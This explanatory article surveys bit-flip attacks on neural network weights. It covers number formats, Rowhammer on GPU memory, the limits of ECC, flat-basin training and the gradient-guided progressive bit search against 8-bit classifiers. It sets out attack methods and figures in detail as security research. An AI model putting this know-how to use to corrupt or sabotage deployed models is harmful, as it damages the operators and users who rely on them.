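# Bit-flip and weight-perturbation attacks on neural networks, and training that flattens the loss basin

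## How weights are stored, and what a flat loss basin is

A bit-flip attack changes chosen bits of a neural network's stored weights to ruin the network or plant hidden behaviour in it. A bit is the smallest unit of computer memory, a 0 or a 1, and a bit flip turns one into the other. Flips also happen by accident, through ageing hardware or stray radiation. Both are cases of weight perturbation, which means any change to the weights, accidental or deliberate. Most defences work in the hardware or the system software around the network. A smaller line of research instead changes the training to try to leave the weights in a flat basin, a region where small changes to them do little harm. It is unclear whether this helps against bit flips, since a single flip can change a weight by a large amount.

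The weights are the numbers that training sets. A network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, usually adds a number to each output (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training stops once the loss is low enough. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement after training, in which the computer loads the finished weights into memory and they stay constant while the network answers requests. Nothing in normal use overwrites a flipped bit, so it affects every answer until somebody reloads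 the weights.

### One flip in three number formats

The harm a bit flip does depends on the format in which the weight is stored. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on hardware monitors that detect such faults, lists 32-bit floating point, 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integers as the formats an attacker may encounter in a deployed network.

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold the exponent, and 23 hold the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it so that it can represent negative exponents. The number 0.002 is 1.024 × 2⁻⁹, so its stored exponent is 118. Flipping the top bit of that exponent adds 128 to it, and the weight becomes 1.024 × 2¹¹⁹, or about 6.8 × 10³⁵. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues,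 2025) gives the same example. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes 0.002 by only about 0.0000000002. The two flips are physically the same event, but the first changes the weight by about 45 orders of magnitude more.

The standard 16-bit float has one sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and it adds 15 to the exponent before storing it. The stored exponent of 0.002 is 6. Flipping its top bit adds 16, and the weight becomes 1.024 × 2⁷, or about 131. This is some 65,000 times the original value, though far below the 10³⁵ that the same flip produces in 32 bits. In the slides for their talk on GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of graphics processors, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar show the same flip turning 0.5 into 32,768. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps all 8 exponent bits and shortens the mantissa to 7, so flipping the top exponent bit changes a weight as much as it does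 in 32 bits.

A quantised network stores its weights as small integers, commonly 8 bits each, and multiplies them by a scale factor that many weights share. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses two's complement, the usual code for signed integers. In 8 bits, the leading bit counts for −128 and the rest for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 5 stands for a weight of 0.05. Flipping its leading bit adds −128, which gives −123 and a weight of −1.23. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the attack by flipping the same bit in a weight stored as 85, which becomes −43.

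| Format | Weight before | Stored bits, before and after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.002 | exponent 01110110 → 11110110 | about 6.8 × 10³⁵ |
| 16-bit float | 0.002 | exponent 00110 → 10110 | about 131 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | integer 00000101 → 10000101 | −1.23 |

Storing weights as integers limits how far bit flips can change them. With a scale of 0.01, an 8-bit weight stays between −1.28 and 1.27 no matter how many of its bits are flipped. In this encoding, some small changes also take more flips than large ones. *DeepNcode* (2024), a paper on protective encodings, tabulates the number of flips between each pair of 4-bit integers. Going from 7 to 6 takes one flip, while going from −7 to −6 takes two.

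This limit doesn't apply to every number in a quantised network, however. A few small blocks stay at high precision, among them the biases of many image networks and the normalisation weights of language models. A typical bias is a 32-bit integer with a very small scale. If that scale were 0.0002 (an invented figure), a flip in one of the highest bits could shift the bias by more than 200,000, against 1.28 at most for the 8-bit weight above. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on six convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. A random flip in a typical bias block disturbed the network's raw outputs 65 to 12,000 times as much as one in a typical 8-bit block, measured by expected squared change. The 8-bit blocks held over 90% of the bits in every network,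 so random flips nearly always landed in them and had little effect. Earlier researchers had good reason to regard quantisation as a protection, but it protects much better against flips spread over the whole network than against flips aimed at its sensitive blocks.

### Rowhammer and error-correcting codes

Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits in memory that one has no permission to write to. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at short intervals. Opening a row to read it switches the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that opening a row many times in quick succession makes some cells in neighbouring rows leak so fast that they lose their contents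 before the next refresh. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. The attacking program only has to read its own memory, but it can corrupt somebody else's data. The attacker cannot choose freely which bits to flip, because the weak cells are sparse, and their positions and the direction in which they flip depend on the individual chip. Manufacturers have since added circuits that refresh the neighbours of frequently opened rows, but attackers have repeatedly found ways past them.

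An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits beside the data that let the memory detect and repair a limited number of flips. Each extra bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The groups overlap, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the bit that flipped. The code on workstation graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run many neural networks, corrects any single flip within a small block of data and detects any two but cannot repair them. Three flips can produce the same failed checks as one flip somewhere else, in which case the memory changes a correct bit and returns wrong data without a warning. NVIDIA, the main maker of these chips, advised customers to switch ECC on after Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips on such a GPU. They found eight flips in all, too few for several to fall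 in one block, and reported that ECC causes a slowdown of up to 10%.

That advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) raised the yield to between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with ECC off. These included 387 double flips, which ECC could have detected but not corrected, and two triple flips, which it would have missed. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on one GPU model, and each such error forces a reset. Multi-bit errors also gave the attackers full control of the machine despite ECC. The demonstrations targeted the system rather than a network's weights, but an intruder with full control can rewrite the weights. On these GPUs, ECC still removes most flips and slows an attack, but it no longer rules one out.

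### What the attacker knows

Neural networks have a reputation for surviving random faults. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of the 2.5 million weights of a small image classifier reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. They object that this kind of test measures the damage to expect from chance. An attacker wants to do the most damage with the fewest changes, and the average damage from random errors is a poor guide to how much is possible.

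Most published attacks assume that the attacker has a copy of the weights. The attacker can then run the network on a private machine, compute gradients, test flips and choose a short list of bits before attacking the deployed network. This assumption is realistic for many language models because companies publish their weights, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relies on such public weights. But every bit on the list must be stored in a memory cell that will flip, and the list goes out of date if the owner keeps training the network after deployment.

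According to Hong and colleagues, an attacker without a copy of the network can't predict a flip's effect and can only hope that it does harm. Abumandour and colleagues have since developed a much more dangerous attack that needs only the architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of the layers, which other researchers have shown how to infer from outside. The architecture is enough to identify the small blocks that the network keeps at high precision, and flips almost anywhere in those blocks can do the damage. When the flips landed in the intended blocks, the attack reduced each of ten networks, including four language models, to the accuracy of blind guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed 24 flips or fewer. Later training by the owner offers little defence because it changes the values in the blocks but doesn't move the blocks.

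An attacker may know a network's weights without being able to control which bits flip. Hong and colleagues distinguish a surgical attacker, who can flip an intended bit, from a blind one, who cannot tell where a flip will land. A copy of the weights is almost useless to a blind attacker. An adaptive attacker knows which defence the owner has used and designs the attack around it. Against a network trained to lie in a flat basin, that would mean repeating the search for harmful bits on the flattened network. Testing the defence only against bits chosen for another network is a weak test.

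### Sharpness and flat basins

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each weight is one coordinate of position. Training moves the weights downhill until they settle in a basin. In a narrow basin, a small change to the weights in any of several directions raises the loss steeply, while in a broad one the weights can move some distance and the loss stays low.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, gave an early version of this idea, defining a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Many of the weights in a flat minimum need only a few digits, whereas those in a sharp minimum need many because a small rounding error would spoil the network. Their algorithm therefore looked for a low-error point surrounded by the largest possible box, where the length of each side is the amount by which one weight can vary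 without changing the outputs much. The larger the box, the fewer bits are needed to store the weights. They wanted better performance on new data, and tested the method on tasks such as predicting a stock index. But they noted that one of their conditions amounted to a "fault tolerance condition", and cited several papers from the early 1990s on networks that survive damage to their weights.

Sharpness puts a number on the idea. It is the amount by which the loss rises within a given distance of the current weights, and one can take either the worst case or the average over all directions. A standard approximation from calculus shows how far apart these can be. Let a be a list of small changes to k weights. Then

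loss change ≈ a·g + ½ aᵀHa

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the k-by-k table of second derivatives of the loss. The term a·g is the rise one would get if the landscape were a tilted plane. The term ½ aᵀHa adds the effect of its curvature.

If the change a has a fixed length e, the squares of its k entries add up to e². A tilted plane rises fastest along its gradient, so for small e the most harmful change points the same way as g and raises the loss by about e|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. For random changes, a and −a are equally likely, so their slope terms cancel and only curvature affects the average. Each entry of a has an average square of e²/k, and products of different entries average to zero, so the average rise is tr(H)e²/(2k). The trace of the Hessian, tr(H), is the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. *Adversarial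 Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) includes both formulas and uses the term "parameter corruption" for a perturbation limited in size or in the number of weights it changes.

Suppose a network has k = 1,000,000 weights, a gradient of length 1, a trace of 1,000, and a change of length e = 0.1. The worst-case rise in loss is then 0.1 and the average is 0.000005, a ratio of 20,000 to one. An individual random change will not match the average exactly. Its slope term may raise or lower the loss, and is typically about e|g|/√k in size, here 0.0001, which is a thousandth of the worst case. The term is this small because a random direction in a million dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random trials are an ineffective way to find out how vulnerable a network is. The same reasoning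 explains how a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under a tiny, carefully chosen change.

At the bottom of a basin the gradient is zero, so e|g| is too, and the worst case, like the average, then depends on curvature. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) gives the worst case as half the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian times e². If the largest eigenvalue in the example were 10, the worst case would be 0.05, still ten thousand times the average. The average depends on the mean of a million eigenvalues, so one steep direction barely changes it. It therefore matters which of the two a training method is designed to reduce. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains on the loss at a nearby point chosen for its high loss, is designed to reduce the worst case, while training with fresh random noise on the weights is designed to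 reduce the average.

Measured sharpness can also be misleading, because two networks with identical outputs can differ in sharpness. In a network whose non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying all the weights leading into a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights leading out of it by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the loss then curves 100 times as strongly along the outgoing weights. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharp minima. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that a later definition of sharpness fixes this problem but leaves others, such as sensitivity to the overall scale of the weights. A lower sharpness figure is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network will withstand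 damage. A more direct test is to damage the network and measure its accuracy.

A more basic difficulty is that the expansion holds only for small changes, because it leaves out terms that grow with the cube and higher powers of e. Many flips are small enough, such as one low in the mantissa or in the last bit of an 8-bit integer, but the flips that attackers look for are usually much larger. In the worked examples, the sign flip in the 8-bit weight is a change of length 1.28, nearly thirteen times the e = 0.1 used above, and it falls on a single weight. The 16-bit flip has length 131. At 6.8 × 10³⁵, the second-order formula no longer predicts the loss, and the flat region around the trained weights may have ended long before. Pranto and colleagues observe that earlier researchers had linked a low Hessian trace to tolerance of quantisation, which changes each weight by a small, bounded amount,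 but that nobody had established whether this tolerance extends to the much larger changes a bit flip can cause.

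## One flipped bit in a floating-point image classifier, from the 2019 study to GPU memory

Neural networks have a reputation for surviving faults, partly because they tolerate pruning. Engineers often delete a large share of a trained network's weights to make it faster, and its accuracy falls only gradually. Networks also tolerate slight noise in their weights. But these changes are numerically small, unlike a flip in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. In 2019, Hong and colleagues measured what one such flip does to a working image classifier.

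### Flipping every bit in turn

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. Eight classified handwritten digits from MNIST, six sorted the small colour pictures of CIFAR10 into ten classes, and five sorted the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes. The smallest had 21,840 weights and the largest, VGG16, had 138 million. They flipped one bit, measured the classifier's accuracy on test images, restored the bit and moved on to the next. They counted a flip as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 10% of its starting value, so a classifier that began at 80% would have to fall below 72%. A weight with at least one harmful bit is an erratic parameter.

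The 2019 study tested every bit of every weight in the digit classifiers, about 700,000 flips for the smallest network. The same test would have taken about 942 days on VGG16, so for the larger networks the study measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images and flipped fewer bits. In the CIFAR10 networks it flipped only the exponent bits. In the ImageNet networks it flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights, repeating the draw five times. Skipping the other bits can only lower the count of erratic parameters, so the ImageNet figures are probably a little low.

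Between 40% and 51% of the weights were erratic in 18 of the 19 networks, and 99% were in the other. Most of the networks had at least one bit that, when flipped, removed over 90% of the accuracy, which leaves a ten-class classifier about as good as guessing. Larger networks were no safer. When Hong and colleagues doubled the layer width of a digit classifier, the share of erratic parameters stayed at 50%, so their number grew.

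### Why one bit does nearly all the damage

Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. In a 32-bit float, any weight with magnitude below 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and unless its magnitude is below about 0.00003, the next three bits are all 1. Flipping the top bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Flipping one of the next three to 0 divides the weight by at least 65,536, which leaves it close to zero, much as if that single weight had been pruned. For a weight between −1 and 1, flipping the sign bit changes the value by at most 2, and flipping a mantissa bit changes it by less.

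The direction of the flip matters for the same reason. Hong and colleagues sorted the harmful flips in five networks by direction, and every flip turned a 0 into a 1. The CIFAR10 version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had 1,185,964 harmful flips from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. A memory cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 is therefore useless for this attack.

Nearly every weight has a 0 in its top exponent bit, yet only about half the weights were erratic. Hong and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, the usual non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A huge positive weight gives its unit an enormous output, which outweighs everything else in the later layers. A huge negative weight tends to produce a huge negative number, which ReLU turns into zero, stopping the damage. In the last layer, which has no ReLU after it, negative weights were erratic too. Replacing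 ReLU in the basic digit classifier with PReLU, a variant that lets negative numbers through, raised the share of erratic parameters from 50% to 99%, which supports this explanation.

Dropout (which switches off random units during training) and batch normalisation (which rescales the outputs of each layer) are common training techniques that tend to keep weights small. When Hong and colleagues tried them, the share of erratic parameters fell by at most 6.3 percentage points. Even a weight of 0.0001 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁴ when its top exponent bit flips. This arithmetic is also the main obstacle for later work that trains networks to have fewer erratic parameters.

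Limiting each layer's outputs worked much better, because it stops the enormous number from spreading. ReLU6 is a version of ReLU that never outputs more than 6. A digit classifier trained with it had 1.4% erratic parameters instead of 50%, with no loss of accuracy. Swapping ReLU6 into an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet reduced the share from 47% to 3%, but accuracy fell from 56.5% to 39.8%. Hong and colleagues then set each layer's limit at the largest output they had observed in normal use. This preserved accuracy and left 5% of the weights erratic in AlexNet and 12% in VGG16.

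Changing the number format worked best. In an 8-bit version of one digit classifier, no single flip was harmful. But this result covers only single flips in one small network, and other researchers soon used gradients to find short series of flips that ruin much larger 8-bit networks.

A single flip can also do more selective harm. In one digit classifier, 141 weights contained a bit whose flip made the network misclassify a particular 4 as a 6 while lowering its overall accuracy by less than 5%. A drop that small would give the network's owner little reason to suspect anything.

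Hong and colleagues also studied transfer learning, in which a company takes a public network, freezes some of its layers and trains the rest for its own task. All the erratic parameters in the frozen layers, and over half of those in the retrained layers, were also erratic in the public network. An attacker who has never seen the company's network can therefore use the public one to plan much of the attack.

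### A simulated Rowhammer attack

An erratic parameter is dangerous only if an attacker can flip the right bit. Hong and colleagues first tried Rowhammer on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise. They switched to a simulation based on a published database of flips that other researchers had produced in 12 memory setups. The number of flips from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538 per setup.

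The first attacker in the 2019 study knows the weights and can place the network in memory over a chosen cell, but needs to find a cell that flips in a useful position. In simulation, this took hammering a median of 64 rows, and 4,679 in the worst setup. At the assumed 200 milliseconds per row, that is about 13 seconds and 16 minutes. The figures were the same for all five ImageNet networks because each had so many vulnerable parameters that almost any position would do.

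A blind attacker who also knows nothing about the network can still do serious damage. About 42% of the weights in VGG16 are erratic, generally because of one of their 32 bits, so a random flip in its weights has roughly a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. About 52 random flips raise that chance to 50%.

Hong and colleagues ran the blind attack on VGG16 25 times in each of the 12 setups, with up to 300 rounds of hammering per run. On average, the network lost over 10% of its accuracy in 15.6 of the 25 runs. In the setup with the most flips, 24 runs succeeded. In the setup with the fewest, only one did, but that run removed over 99% of the accuracy with a single flip. The program running the network crashed in 6 of the 300 runs, so an attacker can usually keep trying.

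Every simulated flip landed in the memory of the program under attack, which favored the attacker. On a real shared machine, a blind attacker may hit the operating system or another user's data instead. Hong and colleagues argue that even an attacker with limited knowledge can influence where programs sit in memory, but they did not test this on hardware.

### The first flips in GPU memory

Lin and colleagues carried out such an attack on real hardware in 2025 with GPUHammer. They targeted an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. They hammered four banks, sections of a memory chip that operate independently, and produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank.

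They then attacked the same five ImageNet networks that Hong and colleagues had used, this time with 16-bit weights. They tried four bit flips, each in a different weak cell and all from 0 to 1. Because a weak cell's position is fixed, they placed the network at a different random distance from the cell on each of 50 attempts, so that the flip hit a different weight. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight and two with the mantissa. The table gives the worst result in 50 attempts for one cell of each kind.

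| Network | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the mantissa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

One exponent flip left each network about as accurate as guessing among the 1,000 classes, which gives 0.1%. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per network, but fewer were enough. With one of the two exponent cells, the most damaging of the first eight attempts removed over 99% of the accuracy, averaged over the five networks.

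The same attack failed on 32-bit weights because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, although Lin and colleagues expect that a search of more banks would find one that does. The attack also required the attacker to run programs on the same card as the victim, with ECC off and a memory manager that immediately reuses released memory. Cloud companies can prevent this sharing. An NVIDIA feature divides a card's memory between users so that their data never lie in the same bank, and Lin and colleagues say this blocks their attack.

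In its July 2025 notice, NVIDIA recommended ECC and added that the risk varies with the memory device, platform, design and settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The advice covered more than the A6000, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families, from Volta to Blackwell.

Besides slowing these cards by up to 10%, ECC reduces their usable memory because its extra bits are stored in ordinary memory. Lin and colleagues put the loss at 6.5%, or about 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth also fell by up to 12% in their tests. These drawbacks help explain why many cards run without ECC. Well after NVIDIA's notice, Lin, Yan and colleagues reported in *GPUBreach* (2026) that two cloud providers were offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

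### The attacks of 2026

Three stronger attacks followed in the spring of 2026. They mainly targeted the machine rather than the neural network, by flipping bits in page tables, which record where each program's data is stored in physical memory. A GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. A flip in the right entry lets a program edit its own page table and so read or change anything in the GPU's memory, including another user's network.

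GDDRHammer and GeForge went further and gave the attacker control of the computer that housed the card. GeForge produced 202 flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks needed the computer's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

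GPUBreach, the third attack, worked while the IOMMU was enabled because it corrupted data that the GPU's driver accepts from the card without checking. Lin and colleagues gained a root shell, which gives full control of the computer. They also extracted secret keys from a cryptographic library and copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory.

None of these attacks worked with ECC on, because their flips were too sparse. GPUThor, which the Toronto team behind GPUHammer published in August 2026, produces flips dense enough to work with ECC on. Attackers open decoy rows to evade the circuits that refresh the neighbours of frequently opened rows. Earlier GPU attacks hammered each decoy as hard as the rows that do the damage. GPUThor concentrates on the damaging rows and hammers them up to 6.6 times as hard.

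The table uses the flip rates that Lin and colleagues compiled for their GPUThor paper. They measured their own rates on four banks per card and scaled them up to a gigabyte.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | Networks reduced to guessing |
| GeForge (spring 2026) | A6000 | 18 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
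| GPUBreach (spring 2026) | A6000 | 45 | Control of the computer, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (spring 2026) | A6000 | 758 | Control of the computer, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | A4000 | 72,768 | Flips only |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 | Flips only |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | Flips only, including two triple flips |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the computer, ECC on |

Some of the older figures are uncertain. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while Lin and colleagues report 94.8. Both are far below the 14,311 per bank that GPUThor produced on the same model of card. For comparison, the strongest published attack on ordinary computer memory reached about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

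### What ECC still stops

ECC would have repaired over 99.5% of GPUThor's flips, if it protects 16 bytes at a time as Lin and colleagues assume. Their rates for the 16 banks they hammered with ECC off add up to about 189,000 flips, and fewer than 800 of these shared a 16-byte block with another flip. A double flip stops the program, so it does not leave a damaged network giving wrong answers. Only the two triple flips would have left wrong data in use. An attacker who only wants to corrupt a few weights therefore has a much harder time with ECC on. The A5000 is the weakest of the four cards, with 306 of the 387 double flips and both triple flips.

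Taking over the machine is easier, because one uncorrected error in a page table can be enough. Lin and colleagues produced some triple flips on the A6000 that ECC missed. They also found a way to exploit double flips. After ECC detects one, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time.

The team ran its ECC tests only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider offered no option to switch ECC on. Lin and colleagues' estimate of one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes on the A5000 is projected from the tests without ECC. Press accounts differ on how much the team demonstrated, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports a root shell with ECC on for all four cards.

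The accounts also differ on the A6000. Lin and colleagues give one uncorrectable error an hour, while The Next Web and CyberInsider (2026) both report a reset about every two hours. Either rate would make long jobs impractical and use up the card's spare rows, since each uncorrectable error permanently retires a row. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 on the whole card, the card sets a flag marking it as defective.

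NVIDIA updated its advice in August, and OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, passed it on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also advises customers to switch on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A new driver cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the hardware.

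NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the rest of the computer. But GPUBreach got through with the IOMMU on, and the GPUThor team also assumed it was on. Isolating users from one another seems safer, though it makes shared GPU time more expensive.

### Cards without known flips, and attacks outside the laboratory

All the flips in these five attacks were in GDDR6. The largest networks usually run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nobody has shown Rowhammer flips there. GPUHammer produced none on the A100, a data-centre card with HBM2e, or even on a laptop RTX 3080, which uses GDDR6. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA reported that GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e and GDDR6X devices it tested. The Next Web adds that the researchers found none on GDDR7, the newest of these memory types.

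Reports conflict on whether NVIDIA's Ada generation, which includes the RTX 40 series and its workstation relatives, is vulnerable to Rowhammer. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* describes the RTX 40 series as apparently safe. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, includes Ada cards among those at risk, but the only two cards he names as successfully attacked, the RTX 3060 and the A6000, belong to the older Ampere generation. Other cards are untested. OSG says its shared pool has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6 but are not on NVIDIA's list of confirmed cases.

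Finding no flips is weak evidence that a GPU's memory is safe. The first attack on the A6000 produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and about a year later a better pattern produced over 7,000 times as many on the same GPU model. A pattern that works on one kind of memory may also fail on another for reasons that an attacker could work around. HBM2e and GDDR7 correct errors inside the chip, which may repair single flips before anyone can observe them. Lin and colleagues conclude that this makes attacks on such memory harder but not impossible.

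No public report describes a GPU Rowhammer attack by criminals or spies. TechSpot wrote in 2025 that nobody was exploiting GPUHammer, and Sims wrote before GPUThor appeared that Rowhammer had not been reported in the wild. The accounts of GPUThor from August onwards do not mention any such attack either. However, a silent flip in a weight would be hard to notice, and the difficulty of the attack may have deterred attackers as much as any defence did. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack easier to copy.

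### Flips in program code

A compiler can turn a trained network into a stand-alone program, in which machine instructions carry out each layer's arithmetic. Like the weights, these instructions are stored in memory. At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that bit flips in this code can ruin the model even when the weights are intact.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer only to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. They then overwrote a single branch, an instruction that chooses which code runs next, in the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices. Image classifiers that relied on the library fell from accuracies of up to 80% to 0%. They consider changing the code stealthier than changing weights, and the attack works on any network that uses the same code.

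Random flips are less likely to have this effect. In the blind attack on VGG16, flips could land in the program's code as well as in the weights, but crashes were rare, probably because the weights filled most of the memory. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can target the code directly. A flat basin can at best help a network tolerate changes in its weights, so it offers no protection when the program does the wrong arithmetic with correct weights.

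## Finding the most damaging bits in an 8-bit network

A flip can move an 8-bit weight only within a fixed range, so researchers expected quantised networks to be much safer than 32-bit ones. Results from random flips were consistent with this. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6%. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found that a single flip in a quantised network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. The 2019 attack searches for the rare single flips that do reduce accuracy, and for flips that reduce it in combination.

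### Progressive bit search

The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a small batch of inputs, 128 or 256 images in most of the tests. The images need no labels because the search treats the undamaged network's answers as correct and uses the loss to measure how far the damaged network departs from them.

Choosing a single flip in ResNet-18 by brute force would require testing all 93.5 million weight bits. Progressive bit search instead uses the gradient to estimate how much a flip would raise the loss. A flip changes a weight by the scale times the bit's place value, and multiplying this change by the weight's gradient gives the estimate.

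In each layer, the search picks the flip it estimates will raise the loss most, makes it, measures the loss on the batch and undoes it. After doing this for every layer, it permanently makes the flip that gave the highest measured loss. It then recalculates the gradients on the damaged network and starts the next round. It stops when the network is no better than guessing.

The table works through the first step for an invented layer of three weights with a scale of 0.01.

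| Weight | Stored integer | Gradient | Most harmful flip | New integer | Change in weight | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | −2 | leading bit, 0 → 1 | −123 | −1.28 | 2.56 |
| −0.20 | −20 | 0.5 | leading bit, 1 → 0 | 108 | +1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 3 | second bit, 0 → 1 | 124 | +0.64 | 1.92 |

The weight of 0.60 has the steepest gradient, but flipping its leading bit would lower the weight and so reduce the loss. Its best flip adds 64 to the integer, half as much as a leading bit could. The search therefore tries the leading bit of the first weight. Suppose the loss was 0.5 and the flip raises it to 1.9. The estimate of 3.06 was too high because it assumed a constant slope over a change as large as 1.28, so the search measures the loss before committing to a flip. It records 1.9, restores the bit and goes on to the next layer. If no other layer's candidate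 gives a loss above 1.9, the search permanently changes the first weight from 0.05 to −1.23.

The attack's public code, elliothe's *BFA*, includes a log of a run on ResNet-18. The first flip changed a stored integer from 21 to −107, and accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.5%. The second changed one from −1 to 127, and accuracy fell to 59.8%. Finding each bit took about two seconds.

Rakin, He and Fan attacked four 8-bit ImageNet classifiers until accuracy fell below 0.2% (random guessing gives 0.1%). They ran the attack five times on each network with different batches of images.

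| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Median flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

Some networks are even more fragile. In a run elliothe published in 2020, flipping one bit reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier designed for phones, from 71.1% to about 0.2%.

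Using fewer bits per weight did not make the networks harder to attack. On CIFAR10, the attack mostly needed between 7 and 25 flips on each of four ResNets of different depths, with no consistent relation to whether the weights had 4, 6 or 8 bits. This is probably because the largest weight in a layer sets the scale, which grows as the number of bits shrinks. Flipping the leading bit therefore moves a weight by roughly the size of that largest weight in any of these formats.

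Position in the network matters much more. When Rakin, He and Fan confined the attack to the first layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR10, 20 flips reduced accuracy to chance, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. An error in an early layer tends to grow as it passes through later layers, though they caution that this explanation may not fit every architecture.

### From a list of bits to real memory

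The 2019 results came from changing numbers in software. On real hardware, few memory cells will flip, so Yao and colleagues first tested the machine's memory to find bits they could flip, then searched only among those. This restriction weakens the attack only slightly because many different sets of bit flips would ruin a network.

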